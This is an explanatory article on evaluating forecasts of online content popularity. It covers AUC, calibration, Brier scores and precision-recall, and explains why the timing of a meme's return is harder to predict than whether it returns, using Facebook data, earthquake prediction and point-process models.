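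Base rates can vary a lot even within one study. Of all the popular image memes that Cheng and colleagues observed in 2014, including those already in circulation when the year began, 59% had more than one burst. The rate was 40% for memes that began that year and 18% for individual copies. If our forecaster were equally good at all three tasks, its alarms would be correct 87%, 75% and 50% of the time, respectively.

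A balanced test sample always gives the result in the top row. A reader who sees only the balanced results may therefore expect 82% of alarms to be correct on a platform where only 4% are.

Raising the threshold avoids many false alarms but misses more returns. If the scores follow bell curves with an AUC of 0.89, a threshold that only 1% of non-returning items pass will catch 28% of the returning ones. At a base rate of 1%, 10,000 items would produce 28 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so precision rises from 4% to 22%. A forecast of a rare event can therefore be useful even when most alarms are false, if checking an item takes little effort.

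### The same ranking with different probabilities

A platform may also want a probability for each item, to compare the risk with the cost of preparing. Suppose two forecasters sort 200 memes into the same two groups but give them different probabilities.

| Group | Memes that returned | Probability from forecaster A | Probability from forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 memes | 70 | 70% | 95% |
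| Other 100 memes | 10 | 10% | 45% |

Both forecasters have the same AUC, 0.81, because they rank the memes identically. But only A is calibrated. B's probabilities imply 140 returns, but there were only 80. A platform that prepares for every meme with at least a 40% chance of returning would prepare for 100 memes using A's forecasts and all 200 using B's.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, examined a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. The paper recommends a calibration plot, which compares forecast probabilities with how often the event happened. A single average could hide probabilities that are too high for some cases and too low for others.

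The Brier score measures the accuracy of the probabilities themselves. If pᵢ is the probability for item i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.2425. Giving every meme the same 40% chance would score 0.24, slightly better than B despite B's AUC of 0.81. The whole difference between A and B comes from B's calibration errors of 25 and 35 percentage points, whose squares average 0.0925.

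A Brier score is hard to interpret without the base rate. Always forecasting the base rate π gives a score of π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when half the items return but only 0.0099 when 1% do, so a forecaster with no skill can get a score as low as 0.01. Researchers often correct for this with a scaled version, 1 − Brier score/[π(1 − π)], where 0 means no better than the base rate and 1 is perfect. On this scale, A scores 0.38 and B scores −0.01.

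The Brier score combines calibration with how well the forecasts separate the groups. *A General Mixture Loss Function to Optimize a Personalized Predictive Model* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated model may get a better Brier score than a well-calibrated one if it separates the groups better, and recommends measuring the two qualities separately.

### Correcting probabilities from a balanced sample

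A model that learns from equal numbers of returning and non-returning items will give probabilities that are too high wherever returns are less common. If the researchers chose the items in each group at random, Bayes' rule gives a simple correction. Let q be the model's probability and π the real base rate. In the balanced sample, the odds of a return before looking at the item are even, so q/(1 − q) reflects only the evidence about that item. On the platform, the starting odds are π/(1 − π). Multiplying the two gives the correct odds, and converting these back to a probability gives

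p = πq / [πq + (1 − π)(1 − q)].

A probability of 80% from the balanced sample becomes 73% if 40% of items return, 17% if 5% do, and 4% if 1% do. The order of the items stays the same, so the AUC does too.

The correction requires an estimate of the base rate for the items the platform will actually score. *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2021) points out that researchers can estimate it even from a biased sample if they adjust for how they drew the sample. The correction won't fix errors the model would have made anyway. To reduce those, a forecaster can collect recent outcomes and fit a logistic regression that converts the old probabilities into new ones. Van Calster and colleagues did this for the tumour model. The regression improved the model's calibration but could not improve its ranking.

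### Is the precision-recall curve better for rare events?

When positive cases are rare, many researchers prefer the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall, another name for the true-positive rate. The area under it is roughly the average precision at the positions of the positive items in the ranking. Guessing gives an area equal to the base rate, while ROC AUC for guessing is 0.5 whatever the base rate.

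The two forecasters who ranked eight memes in different orders both had an AUC of 0.81, but their average precision differs. The first put the returning memes in places 1, 2, 4 and 6, so precision at those places is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6, which averages 0.85. The second put them in places 1, 3, 4 and 5, which gives an average of 0.80. If we replace each non-returning meme with 99 copies, both AUCs stay at 0.81 but the averages fall to 0.51 and 0.27. The second forecaster's average falls further because the early mistake now puts 99 false alarms ahead of three of the four returning memes.

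Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argued for the precision-recall curve in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, using simulations and genetic data. In one simulation, a threshold that caught half of the 1,000 positive cases had a precision of about 75% with 1,000 negative cases and 25% with 10,000, although its point on the ROC curve was the same. They also tested five programs that search for a particular type of gene, using 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates. The program with the highest ROC AUC, 0.886, had a precision-recall area of only 0.054. Another program had a lower ROC AUC, 0.772, but about twice the precision-recall area, 0.106.

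*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the common conclusion that precision-recall area is generally better than ROC AUC for rare events. It proves that correcting any pair of neighbouring items in the wrong order raises ROC AUC by the same amount, but raises precision-recall area more if the pair is near the top of the ranking.

In the first forecaster's ranking of eight memes, swapping either the memes in places 3 and 4 or those in places 5 and 6 would raise the AUC from 13/16 to 14/16. Average precision gives more weight to the top of the list, so the first swap would raise it from 0.85 to 0.92 and the second only to 0.89. Whether the top deserves that extra weight depends on how people will use the forecast. The weighting may suit an advertiser who will pay to promote only a few posts, but not a moderator who has to avoid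 missing a dangerous one.

The extra weight can also favour some groups of items over others. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive, and repeatedly made whichever change to the ranking most improved either precision-recall area or ROC AUC. Optimising precision-recall area improved the ranking mainly within the group with more positives, and in one version made it worse within the other group. Both groups improved together when the changes were chosen by ROC AUC. Tests on four real datasets gave mixed results where the groups had similar base rates, but the bias tended to grow as the difference in base rates increased. On a social platform, choosing models by precision-recall area could similarly improve forecasts for celebrities' posts, which often succeed, while making forecasts for ordinary users' posts worse.

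McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that the precision-recall area is better than ROC AUC for rare events. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that didn't make the claim. Van Calster and colleagues advise against using the precision-recall area in medicine because it leaves out correctly dismissed cases and has no clear interpretation. But *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still says ROC AUC can be deceptive when one class is rare, and *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects ROC AUC for tasks where the proportion of false alarms must stay low.

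Much of this dispute arises because a score can be used to judge a model's alarms or to choose between models. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that ROC AUC doesn't show how reliable the alarms will be, but that is no reason to choose between models by the area under the precision-recall curve, as McDermott and colleagues point out. Both areas average over thresholds that a particular user may never choose. If fact-checkers can examine 100 items a day, they would learn more from the precision and recall for the top 100 than from either area.

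### Weighing false alarms against missed returns

A platform that knows how many false alarms it will accept for each correct alarm can use net benefit, the measure that Van Calster and colleagues recommend for decisions. If fact-checkers are willing to prepare for 20 rumours to catch one that returns, they accept 19 false alarms per correct alarm, so each false alarm cancels 1/19 of the benefit of a correct one.

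The forecaster who is right about 82% of each group has a net benefit per 10,000 items of 410 − 1,710/19 at a base rate of 5%, equivalent to 320 correct alarms with no false ones. At a base rate of 1%, the net benefit is 82 − 1,782/19, or about −12, so the fact-checkers would do better to ignore the forecasts. The stricter threshold that gave 28 correct alarms and 99 false ones raises the net benefit to about 23, which makes the forecasts useful again. A fair comparison also includes preparing for every item, which has a net benefit of 0 at the 5% base rate and is much worse than doing nothing at 1%.

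When researchers test a model, often nobody knows how large the loss from a false alarm is relative to the loss from a missed return. Researchers can average the model's total loss over a range of plausible values, and Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, showed that AUC is equivalent to an average of this kind. He objected that the weights in the average depend on the forecaster. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of c and a missed return causes a loss of 1 − c. If the probabilities are calibrated, acting whenever the probability is above c minimizes the expected loss. Hand found that AUC gives each value of c a weight that depends on how many of the forecaster's own probabilities are close to it.

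Suppose one forecaster gives most items probabilities near 5%, while another gives most items probabilities near 50%. AUC would evaluate the first mainly for situations where a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and the second mainly for situations where the two errors are equally bad. But how bad each error is depends on the platform, whichever forecaster it uses. Hand likens comparing forecasters by AUC to measuring two people's heights with rulers marked in different units.

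Hand proposed the H measure, which uses the same weights for every forecaster. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) revised the standard weights to suit unbalanced data. The new weights peak where c equals the base rate, so missing a rare event is penalized much more heavily than a false alarm.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that AUC is consistent across forecasters when used only to measure ranking. They also questioned Hand's assumption that people always choose the best threshold for their costs. If the threshold is instead the score of a randomly chosen item, and all values of c are equally likely, expected loss falls linearly as AUC rises, and the line is the same for every forecaster. This answers the objection that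 AUC is inconsistent, but few platforms would choose a threshold by picking an item at random. With equal numbers of positive and negative items, even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4 when the threshold is chosen this way.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) showed that the inconsistency remains even when costs aren't mentioned. They accept AUC when people act on a fixed proportion of items, such as the top-scoring posts that reviewers have time to check. But using it then means treating every proportion from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which they consider seldom if ever appropriate. A team that can check only 1% of posts, for example, doesn't need to know how well a forecaster would do if the team checked 60%.

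AUC is a valid measure of how well scores separate two groups, as Hand and Anagnostopoulos agreed in 2021. Hand's objection therefore doesn't undermine the comparison between forecasts of whether memes return and forecasts of when they return.

### Where "popular" begins

AUC can also change when researchers change the threshold that separates popular from unpopular items. Miotto and Altmann (2014), in *Predictability of Extreme Events in Social Media*, studied 16.2 million YouTube videos, 4.6 million questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, 0.8 million Usenet discussions and 72,246 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*. They grouped items by one piece of information, such as category or early views, and calculated the best score any forecaster could get from it. Their measure is 2 × AUC − 1, converted to AUC in the table.

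| Event | Information | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Video passes 1,000 views in 20 days | Day of the week | 0.52 |
| Video passes 1,000 views in 20 days | Category | 0.66 |
| Video passes 1,000 views in 20 days | Views after three days | 0.95 |
| Paper passes 7,500 views in two years | Number of authors | 0.60 |
| Paper passes 7,500 views in two years | Views after two months | 0.97 |

About 6% of the videos and 1% of the papers passed these thresholds. The most extreme successes were the easiest to tell apart from everything else. When Miotto and Altmann raised the thresholds, the scores rose on all four sites, whether the forecasts used early attention or details available at publication.

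The scores rose because groups of items differ more in their chances of extreme success than of moderate success, not just because extreme success is rarer. Miotto and Altmann showed that if the event is finishing within a certain range of views, narrowing the range makes the event rarer but no easier to predict. Suppose half of all videos are music and half are sport. If 4% of music videos and 2% of sport videos pass 1,000 views, predicting from category alone gives an AUC of 0.59. If 0.4% and 0.1% pass 10,000 views, the AUC is 0.65, because music videos are now four times as likely as sport videos to succeed, rather than twice as likely. Although the AUC is higher, a forecaster who predicts that every music video will pass 10,000 views is right only 0.4% of the time, compared with 4% for 1,000 views.

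Big hits are easier to rank above other items, but it may still be hard to say which of the top-ranked items will succeed, so calling big hits easier to predict is misleading without that qualification. The predicted probabilities of success can also be wrong. In *Stochastic dynamics and the predictability of big hits in online videos* (2016), Miotto, Kantz and Altmann analysed view histories for 10 million YouTube videos. They found that traditional models, in which a video gains views in proportion to those it already has, considerably underestimate an ordinary video's chance of becoming a big hit, because very large jumps in views are more common than those models predict.

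Leaving out items near the threshold also raises the AUC. The 2014 Facebook study did this when it compared only the largest and smallest quarters of cascades. Two studies that define popularity differently can therefore report different AUCs even if their models are equally good.

### What to report with a yes-or-no forecast

Current medical guidance offers a good starting point. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of Van Calster and colleagues' review, assesses 32 measures and treats four items as essential: AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the probabilities for cases with and without the event. For forecasts of online popularity, a report should contain:

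- The exact event, including the popularity threshold and the horizon, because changing either can change the score.
- The base rate on the platform and in the test sample, with the number of positive cases and any rules for leaving items out. Without these, readers can't work out how reliable the alarms will be.
- The AUC with its 95% interval, from a test on later items, to show how well the model separates the two groups.
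- A calibration plot and the Brier score, beside the score from always forecasting the base rate. These show whether users can take the probabilities at face value.
- A plot of the probabilities for positive and negative items, which shows how much the groups overlap and where a stricter threshold might help.
- The number of correct alarms, false alarms and missed events at a threshold that someone would actually use, or for the number of items they have time to check. These figures show the workload and what the platform would miss.
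- The net benefit over a reasonable range of costs, compared with acting on every item and on none, because a forecast with a high AUC can still be worse than either.

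## Why is the date of a return harder to forecast than the return?

Suppose an item that has faded is equally likely to return on any given day, however long it has been quiet. Its hazard, the rate at which a return happens now given that it hasn't happened yet, is then constant. A forecaster who knows this rate can be almost certain that the item will return within a year but have little idea which week it will return.

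### Waiting at a constant rate

A constant hazard produces waits that follow the exponential distribution. NIST's *Exponential*, part of an engineering handbook from the US standards agency, gives the chance that the event has happened by time t as

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt),

where λ is the hazard and 1/λ is the average wait. If returns come every 30 days on average, λ is 1/30 per day. The chance of a return within 300 days is 1 − e^(−10), or 99.995%. Only about one item in 22,000 would still be waiting.

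To find the day by which a proportion p of the items have returned, set F(t) equal to p and solve for t:

t = −30 ln(1 − p).

By this calculation, 10% of items return within 3.2 days, half within 20.8 days and 90% within 69.1 days. A forecaster who had to name the week of an item's return would do best to choose the first, but would be right only 21% of the time.

Waiting doesn't narrow the range of likely return dates. If the item has already been quiet for 60 days, its average further wait is still 30 days, and the middle 80% still run from 3 to 69 days. The exponential is the only continuous distribution with this property.

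Most real hazards change over time, but according to the handbook, a forecaster can approximate a changing hazard with a separate constant rate for each week or month. If the hazard over the whole period adds up to H, the chance of at least one return is 1 − e^(−H). Moving some of the hazard from March to June doesn't change H, so a forecaster needs only the total to predict whether an item will return. Predicting the date also requires knowing how the hazard is spread over the period, and the forecaster can name a narrow range of dates only if most of the hazard falls within a few days.

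The waits on Facebook varied more than a single constant hazard would produce. An exponential distribution with the same 14-day median would have 23% of waits last 30 days or more, but Cheng and colleagues found that over 30% of returning memes took at least a month. This surplus of long waits could arise because memes return at different rates or because the hazard falls as people lose interest. There is some evidence that rates differ, since a meme had a 40% chance of returning after its first burst, but one that had already returned once had a 60% chance of returning again. This would happen if the memes that had returned were mostly those with high rates, although a return may also make another more likely by creating new copies.

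### An example with two types of item

If all memes had the same constant hazard of returning and were observed for the same period, no forecaster could rank them better than chance, and the AUC would be 0.5 both for whether they return and for when. An AUC of 0.89 is possible only because memes differ. The following invented example shows how differences in the hazard can make returns easy to forecast and their timing hard.

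Suppose a forecaster follows 20,000 items, each for one observation period, such as a year. Half are slow, averaging 0.2 returns per period, and half are fast, averaging 3. The forecaster knows which group each item is in, and nothing else about an item affects its chances. A slow item has a 1 − e^(−0.2) = 0.18 chance of returning during the period, and a fast item has a 1 − e^(−3) = 0.95 chance.

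| Outcome | Slow items | Fast items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 1,813 | 9,502 | 11,315 |
| Did not return | 8,187 | 498 | 8,685 |

The forecaster gives every fast item a higher score than every slow one. Let h be the share of positive cases with the higher score and f the share of negative cases with it. Since pairs with equal scores count as half right, the AUC is

AUC = 1/2 + (h − f)/2.

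Fast items make up 84.0% of those that returned and 5.7% of those that did not, so the AUC is 0.5 + (0.840 − 0.057)/2 = 0.89.

For the timing forecast, keep only the 11,315 items that returned and look at the wait before each one's first return. The expected number of items that have returned by time t is

10,000(1 − e^(−0.2t)) + 10,000(1 − e^(−3t)).

This reaches half of 11,315 when t is 0.243, so the median wait is 24% of the period.

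| First wait | Slow items | Fast items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter than the median | 475 | 5,182 | 5,657 |
| Longer than the median | 1,338 | 4,320 | 5,658 |

To forecast long waits, the forecaster now gives the slow items the higher score. Slow items make up 23.6% of the long waits and 8.4% of the short ones, so the AUC is 0.5 + (0.236 − 0.084)/2 = 0.58.

No forecaster could do better in this example, because only an item's type can be known in advance, and chance alone determines which items of the same type return sooner.

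Knowing an item's type helps much less in predicting when it will return than whether it will, because the probabilities differ less between types. An item's chance of returning is either 18% or 95%, depending on its type. Among items that return, the chance of a long wait is 74% for slow items and 45% for fast ones, and most are fast. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, van Dalen (2026) showed how strongly the spread of probabilities limits the AUC. Van Dalen assigned each of 100,000 simulated people a risk of some event, then generated events with exactly those risks, so the risk scores were perfectly accurate. The AUC was 0.93 when most risks were close to 0% or 100%, but 0.67 when they followed a bell curve centred on 50%. Narrowing the bell curve to between 25% and 75% reduced the AUC to 0.58.

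In the two-type example, the spread is narrow partly because observation ends. If we followed every item until it returned, slow items would take 15 times as long as fast ones on average. The slow items that return within the period take 0.48 of a period on average, compared with 0.28 for fast items, because those with the longest waits haven't returned by the time it ends. With unlimited observation, the forecaster's AUC for timing would be 0.87.

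The rates of 0.2 and 3 were chosen to produce AUCs close to the published ones, so the match is not evidence that Facebook memes come in two types. The example's median wait is also longer than Facebook's, relative to the length of the record. On Facebook, the median wait was 14 days, and the record of a meme that began in 2014 covered 202 days on average, so the wait was about 7% of the record. Raising the fast rate from 3 to 12 lowers the example's median wait to 7% as well. The AUCs are then 0.92 for whether items return and 0.63 for timing, which is still a large gap.

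### Is the gap an artefact of the test?

The Facebook timing forecast covered only memes that returned, and it predicted only whether the wait was longer than the median. These restrictions might have made timing look less predictable than it was. In the two-type example, leaving out items that had not returned by the end of the period lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.58.

The two restrictions alone can't explain the AUC of 0.58 for the wait before the second burst, because the forecast of that burst's relative size had both restrictions too and scored 0.78. Both forecasts also used the same information. With only the timing and size of the first burst, the AUC was 0.76 for relative size and 0.55 for the wait. Adding measurements of the people, the network and the copies raised the AUC for the wait to just 0.58, although the same additions raised the AUC for whether a meme would return from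 0.74 to 0.89.

Splitting a measurement into high and low discards information and often makes relationships look weaker. Morera, Dane’el and colleagues (2023), in *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research*, give an example with 612 participants. Health literacy scores explained 8.8% of the variation in how accurately people read nutrition labels, but only 2.0% after the researchers split the scores into low and high. Unlike the Facebook study, however, they split the predictor rather than the outcome.

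Splitting the outcome at the median tends to raise the AUC compared with ranking every pair of memes. Two memes on opposite sides of the median usually have waits that differ more than those of two memes chosen at random, so they are easier to put in order. Suppose the forecaster's scores and the logarithms of the waits follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ. The two chances of getting a pair in the right order are

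opposite sides of the median: 1/2 + (2/π) arcsin(ρ/√2),

any two memes: 1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(ρ).

If the prediction from the first burst and the logarithm of the wait are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.18 between them gives an AUC of 0.58 for separating waits above the median from waits below it, and a 0.56 chance of ordering two random waits correctly. On this assumption, the median split made timing look slightly more predictable than it was. The first burst accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the logarithm of the wait. For relative size, the AUC of 0.78 corresponds to a correlation of 0.60, or 36% of the variation.

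The end of the record is a more serious problem because it mainly removes the longest waits. A meme that came back the following January, for example, has no second burst in the data. The cut-off doesn't directly affect size in this way, since a late burst is missing whatever its size. Part of the difference between 0.78 and 0.58 may therefore come from the cut-off. But timing forecasts can score higher than 0.58 despite it. When Cheng and colleagues made forecasts for individual copies, the AUC for timing was 0.68, even though the record ended at the same time and the average wait was longer, at 41 days.

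### Outside triggers

Cheng and colleagues suggest that new uploads make it harder to forecast when a whole meme will return than when a single copy will, because a new upload may have little connection with the first burst.

Large pages seem to play an important part in this. In the second bursts of returning memes, copies uploaded by pages accounted for more than 70% of reshares. Pages posted a new copy about half the time instead of resharing an existing one, while ordinary users did so 2% of the time. Since a page typically had tens of thousands of followers, an old picture could reach a large new audience within hours of a single upload. A forecaster may be able to tell from the first burst that the picture would appeal to those followers, but not that someone running the page will decide to post it six weeks later.

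The scores for different kinds of information fit this explanation. Measurements of a meme's copies predicted whether it would return better than any other kind of information, with an AUC of 0.82 on their own, but their AUC for timing was only 0.54. A meme that already exists in hundreds of copies has many chances of being revived, so the number of copies helps predict whether it will return. The number is little help in predicting which copy will take off or on which day, and only 6% of copies ever got ten reshares in a day.

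Outside events also largely determined when bursts came in the researchers' simulation of recurrence, where they introduced 50 copies of each meme into the network at random times. The simulation can therefore reproduce the pattern of returns but offers no way to forecast their dates.

Pages may also post an old meme because it is already popular again, so this evidence doesn't show how many returns began with a page. Returns can also depend on people who connect different groups. In 13% of the returning memes, most of the people in the first burst came from one country and most of those in the second came from another. Someone had to bring the meme from one group to the other, and the first burst would rarely show when that would happen.

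### Uneven human activity

People also tend to act at irregular times. In *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (2005), Barabási examined the email records of several thousand people. They typically sent several messages in quick succession and then none for a long time. For one user, the chance of a gap of length τ was roughly proportional to 1/τ. Under this rule, a gap of 1 to 10 minutes is as likely as a gap of 10 to 100 minutes or 100 to 1,000 minutes.

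Barabási explained the pattern with a model of a to-do list. Each task has a random priority, and a person always does the task with the highest priority, then replaces it with a new one. Urgent tasks get done almost immediately, while a task with a very low priority may wait a long time. In simulations, the waits followed the 1/τ pattern even when the list had only two tasks. When the simulated person chose tasks at random, the waits were exponentially distributed. The email user's reply times also followed the 1/τ pattern and were unrelated to the size of the messages.

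Posting an old picture is rarely urgent, so someone who saves a meme in March might post it that evening or not until November, depending on what else they have to do. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model like Barabási's might help explain the long quiet periods between bursts of sharing.

It's not settled that priorities cause the pattern in email. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (2024), an overview of this research, cites a rival explanation from 2008, in which people send messages at random but at a rate that varies with the time of day and the day of the week. The difference matters for forecasting because a forecaster knows when nights and weekends will come but can't see a person's priorities. Daily and weekly rhythms could explain gaps of hours or days, but not the weeks or months between a meme's bursts.

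Irregular habits matter most when few people are involved. The first burst of a returning meme had about 15,500 reshares on average, so early and late sharers largely balance out and the burst can rise and fall fairly smoothly. But a return may begin with one person, and its date then depends on how long that person waits to share. Uneven activity is therefore a plausible cause of unpredictable dates, but the evidence is indirect because Barabási studied email, not meme sharing.

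### Chance in the first few shares

Once someone has uploaded a new copy, luck affects how soon it becomes popular. The cascade may grow quickly if the first person to share it happens to have many interested friends, but otherwise it may take several days to reach the same size. Luck matters less once hundreds of people have shared the copy.

In models of epidemics, this early luck moves the whole growth curve forwards or backwards in time. *Computation of random time-shift distributions for stochastic population models* (2023) gives a formula for the shift. Let I(t) be the average growth curve and r the rate at which it initially grows. An actual outbreak that takes off follows approximately I(t + τ), where

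τ = (1/r) ln(W/E[W]).

W measures how far chance has put a cascade ahead or behind, and E[W] is the average of W. If early luck gives a cascade four times the average number of shares, it is two doublings ahead. This lead is two days if shares double daily and two weeks if they double weekly.

This luck need not change the size of the burst. *Approximating the epidemic curve* (2013) shows that an outbreak in a large population either stays small or follows a nearly fixed curve, which chance only moves earlier or later. A forecaster who knew an item's appeal could therefore roughly predict the size of a burst if it took off, but not exactly when it would peak.

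In the simplest growth model, every sharer keeps causing new shares at the same constant rate. When a cascade in this model starts with one person, W follows an exponential distribution. The top of its middle 80% is 22 times the bottom, or about 4.5 doublings. If shares double every week, the middle 80% of possible dates for the peak therefore covers about a month. Starting with 25 people instead of one reduces the range to about five days.

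Small differences in appeal can also change the date. In the 2013 model, an outbreak stays hard to notice for about ln N/ln μ generations, where N is the population and μ is the number of people each person infects at the start. It then runs its course in comparatively few generations. In a community of a million people, the slow phase lasts about 34 generations if μ is 1.5 and 53 if it is 1.3. Both values can produce a large burst, but almost 20 generations apart. On a chart of daily shares, the slow phase would look like part of the lull.

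On Facebook, early luck probably moved most returns by days rather than months. The first bursts of returning memes lasted 9.3 days on average, including the decline, so their shares must have doubled quickly while they were rising. A shift of a few days could easily put a meme on the wrong side of a 14-day median, but it can't explain why one meme returned after two weeks and another after six months. That difference is more likely to depend on when someone posted a new copy or brought the meme to a new group.

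### The comparison with earthquakes

Seismologists can often estimate the chance of an earthquake over several decades, but they can't give its date. The US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities* that most long-term probabilities come from the average rate of past earthquakes, assuming that the annual rate is constant. A prediction has to give the date and time, the place and the magnitude. According to USGS, no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake.

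ABC News' *Odds of major earthquake striking San Francisco Bay Area* (September 2026) reported a new USGS estimate of a 74% chance that an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 will strike the area within 30 years. At a constant rate, that is a 4.4% chance in any one year and 0.09% in any one week. The earthquake is likely to happen within the 30 years, but a forecast of the exact week would almost certainly be wrong.

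Seismologists once tried to forecast an earthquake to within a fairly narrow range of dates. USGS's *September 28, 2004—M 6.0 earthquake captured* lists earthquakes of about magnitude 6 near Parkfield, California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of one every 22 years. According to USGS, the seismologists Bakun and Lindh predicted in 1985, with 95% confidence, that the next would come by 1993. It came more than a decade late, on 28 September 2004, though NASA Earth Observatory notes that its magnitude and behaviour matched the forecast. In *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005) found no obvious warning signs beforehand and concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still not possible.

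The 95% confidence depended on the earthquakes being regular, but the gaps between them had ranged from 12 to 32 years. If the hazard had been constant and the average wait 22 years, the chance of an earthquake in the nine years from 1985 to 1993 would have been 34%. The chance of waiting at least 38 years, as happened at Parkfield, would have been 18%, so the delay would not have been surprising.

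A long silence probably makes a meme less likely to return, as people forget it or lose interest, whereas it makes a major earthquake more likely. The Bay Area estimate rose by about two percentage points from the previous study because more time had passed without a major earthquake, allowing stress to build up on the faults. Unlike earthquakes, memes return because people bring them back, and some of those people know in advance when they will do it. Someone who runs a page may schedule an old picture weeks ahead, so a forecaster who could see the schedule might be able to date a return that nothing in the first burst indicated.

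## When can timing be forecast, and how should such forecasts be scored?

When content is tied to the calendar, it can be easier to forecast when it will return than whether it will. Cheng and colleagues saw a meme about the clocks changing come back at both of the year's clock changes, which in the United States fell on 9 March and 2 November 2014, 238 days apart. A forecaster could not have predicted the November date from the shape of the March burst, but could have named the week after reading the picture. Predicting whether people would share the same picture again or a newer joke about the clock change would have been harder.

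The timing forecasts that scored an AUC of 0.58 ignored the subject of the picture, so that score doesn't apply to every kind of content. A forecaster who also looked up the dates of holidays, elections and sports finals could do much better on memes that depend on those events. One year of shares isn't enough to learn such dates from the data alone, because an annual event happens only once in it.

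### Known dates, uncertain outcomes

Economic announcements show how much knowing an event's date helps a forecaster. In *Exact Phase-Type Point Processes for Certified Measurement and Prediction of Event Streams*, Dutta (2026) studied trading in six markets around 670 scheduled announcements, such as inflation figures and central bank decisions, between January 2022 and August 2026. Traders knew when each announcement would come but not what it would contain.

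Dutta fitted a Hawkes process, which separates the direct reaction to the news from trading set off by earlier trading. For comparison, the model included placebo periods at the same time of day and on the same weekday, but without an announcement. The direct reaction was at least 50% larger than the placebo for only five of the 11 types of announcement. It was 8.5 times as large for US consumer prices, while decisions by the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan had no clear direct effect. For the five types that met this threshold, half of the extra activity came within 16 to 137 seconds and 90% within 5 to 11 minutes. The timing of a reaction was predictable almost to the minute, but a scheduled announcement wasn't certain to cause one.

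Claims about seasonal memes need a similar comparison. Some pictures unrelated to mothers will also return in the week of Mother's Day, so a forecaster should check whether pictures about mothers return more often that week than other pictures do, and more often than they themselves do in ordinary weeks.

### When will a spreading post reach its peak?

Timing is also easier to forecast while a post is still spreading. In *Burst Time Prediction in Cascades*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2015) tried to forecast when Weibo posts would peak, using 300,000 popular posts that averaged about 80 reposts each. Some posts spread for hours and others for days, so the researchers scaled their time windows to each post's age. If they divided the time so far into ten windows, each window lasted one hour for a ten-hour-old post and one day for a ten-day-old post. They tried to predict which window would have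 the most reposts in the post's whole history.

The first task was to predict whether the peak would come in the next window. The best of seven standard methods had an AUC of 0.934 and was 92.4% accurate. The most useful measurements were the hour, the day of the week, and the number and spacing of earlier, smaller peaks, which gave nearly 90% accuracy by themselves. Measurements of how fast reposts were arriving and increasing gave less than 66%. Daily routines may explain some of this difference, since a post spreading late at night often doesn't reach a larger audience until morning.

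The test was easier than forecasting on a live platform. For each positive case, the researchers stopped the record exactly one window before the peak, which was possible only because they already knew when it came. They stopped the negative cases at other times, sometimes after the peak, and a post already in decline is fairly easy to recognise. A forecaster watching a live post would have to ask many times whether it was about to peak, and the answer would usually be no.

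The researchers then predicted which of several future windows would contain the peak. Their method first predicts whether the peak will fall in the next window and moves on to the following one only if the prediction is no. The table gives the average error as a proportion of the number of windows.

| Method | 2 windows | 5 windows | 8 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.250 | 0.320 | 0.336 |
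| SpikeM, a model of how bursts rise and fall | 0.108 | 0.246 | 0.267 |
| One classifier choosing among all windows | 0.060 | 0.172 | 0.188 |
| Window by window, using only repost counts | 0.056 | 0.186 | 0.192 |
| Window by window, using all information | 0.042 | 0.142 | 0.152 |

With eight one-hour windows, the full method was wrong by about 1.2 hours on average, compared with 2.7 hours for a random choice. But random choice is a weak baseline. If the peaks were spread evenly over the eight windows, always choosing the same middle window would give an average error of 2 hours (a score of 0.25), slightly better than SpikeM but clearly worse than the full method.

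This task differs from forecasting a return after a lull. Every post has a highest peak, and the second test included only posts whose peak fell in one of the windows, so the method never had to predict that no peak was coming. It could also use activity up to the moment of the forecast, whereas a faded meme may have had no shares for weeks. The windows were also short. The first burst of a returning meme on Facebook lasted 9.3 days on average, which would give windows of just under a day, so a return 32 days later would fall in about the 35th window. Accuracy was already declining over the first five.

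### How well do models predict the next event?

Many recent models learn from sequences of events, such as retweets or purchases, and predict when the next one will come. *Advances in Temporal Point Processes* (Zhou, Kong and colleagues, 2025) surveys Bayesian, neural and language-model versions, and explains that a model can specify either the hazard or the distribution of waiting times, because each determines the other. Such a model therefore gives a probability for every date, but researchers often reduce this forecast to a single predicted time and measure its error. Dutta compared a new neural model, EPT-X, with published results for nine others by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error. The errors for retweets are in seconds, and the other datasets use their own units.

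| Data | EPT-X | Best of the nine | Median of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 0.327 | 0.324 | 0.332 |
| Retweets | 14,402 | 15,589 | 16,109 |
| New York taxi trips | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.284 |
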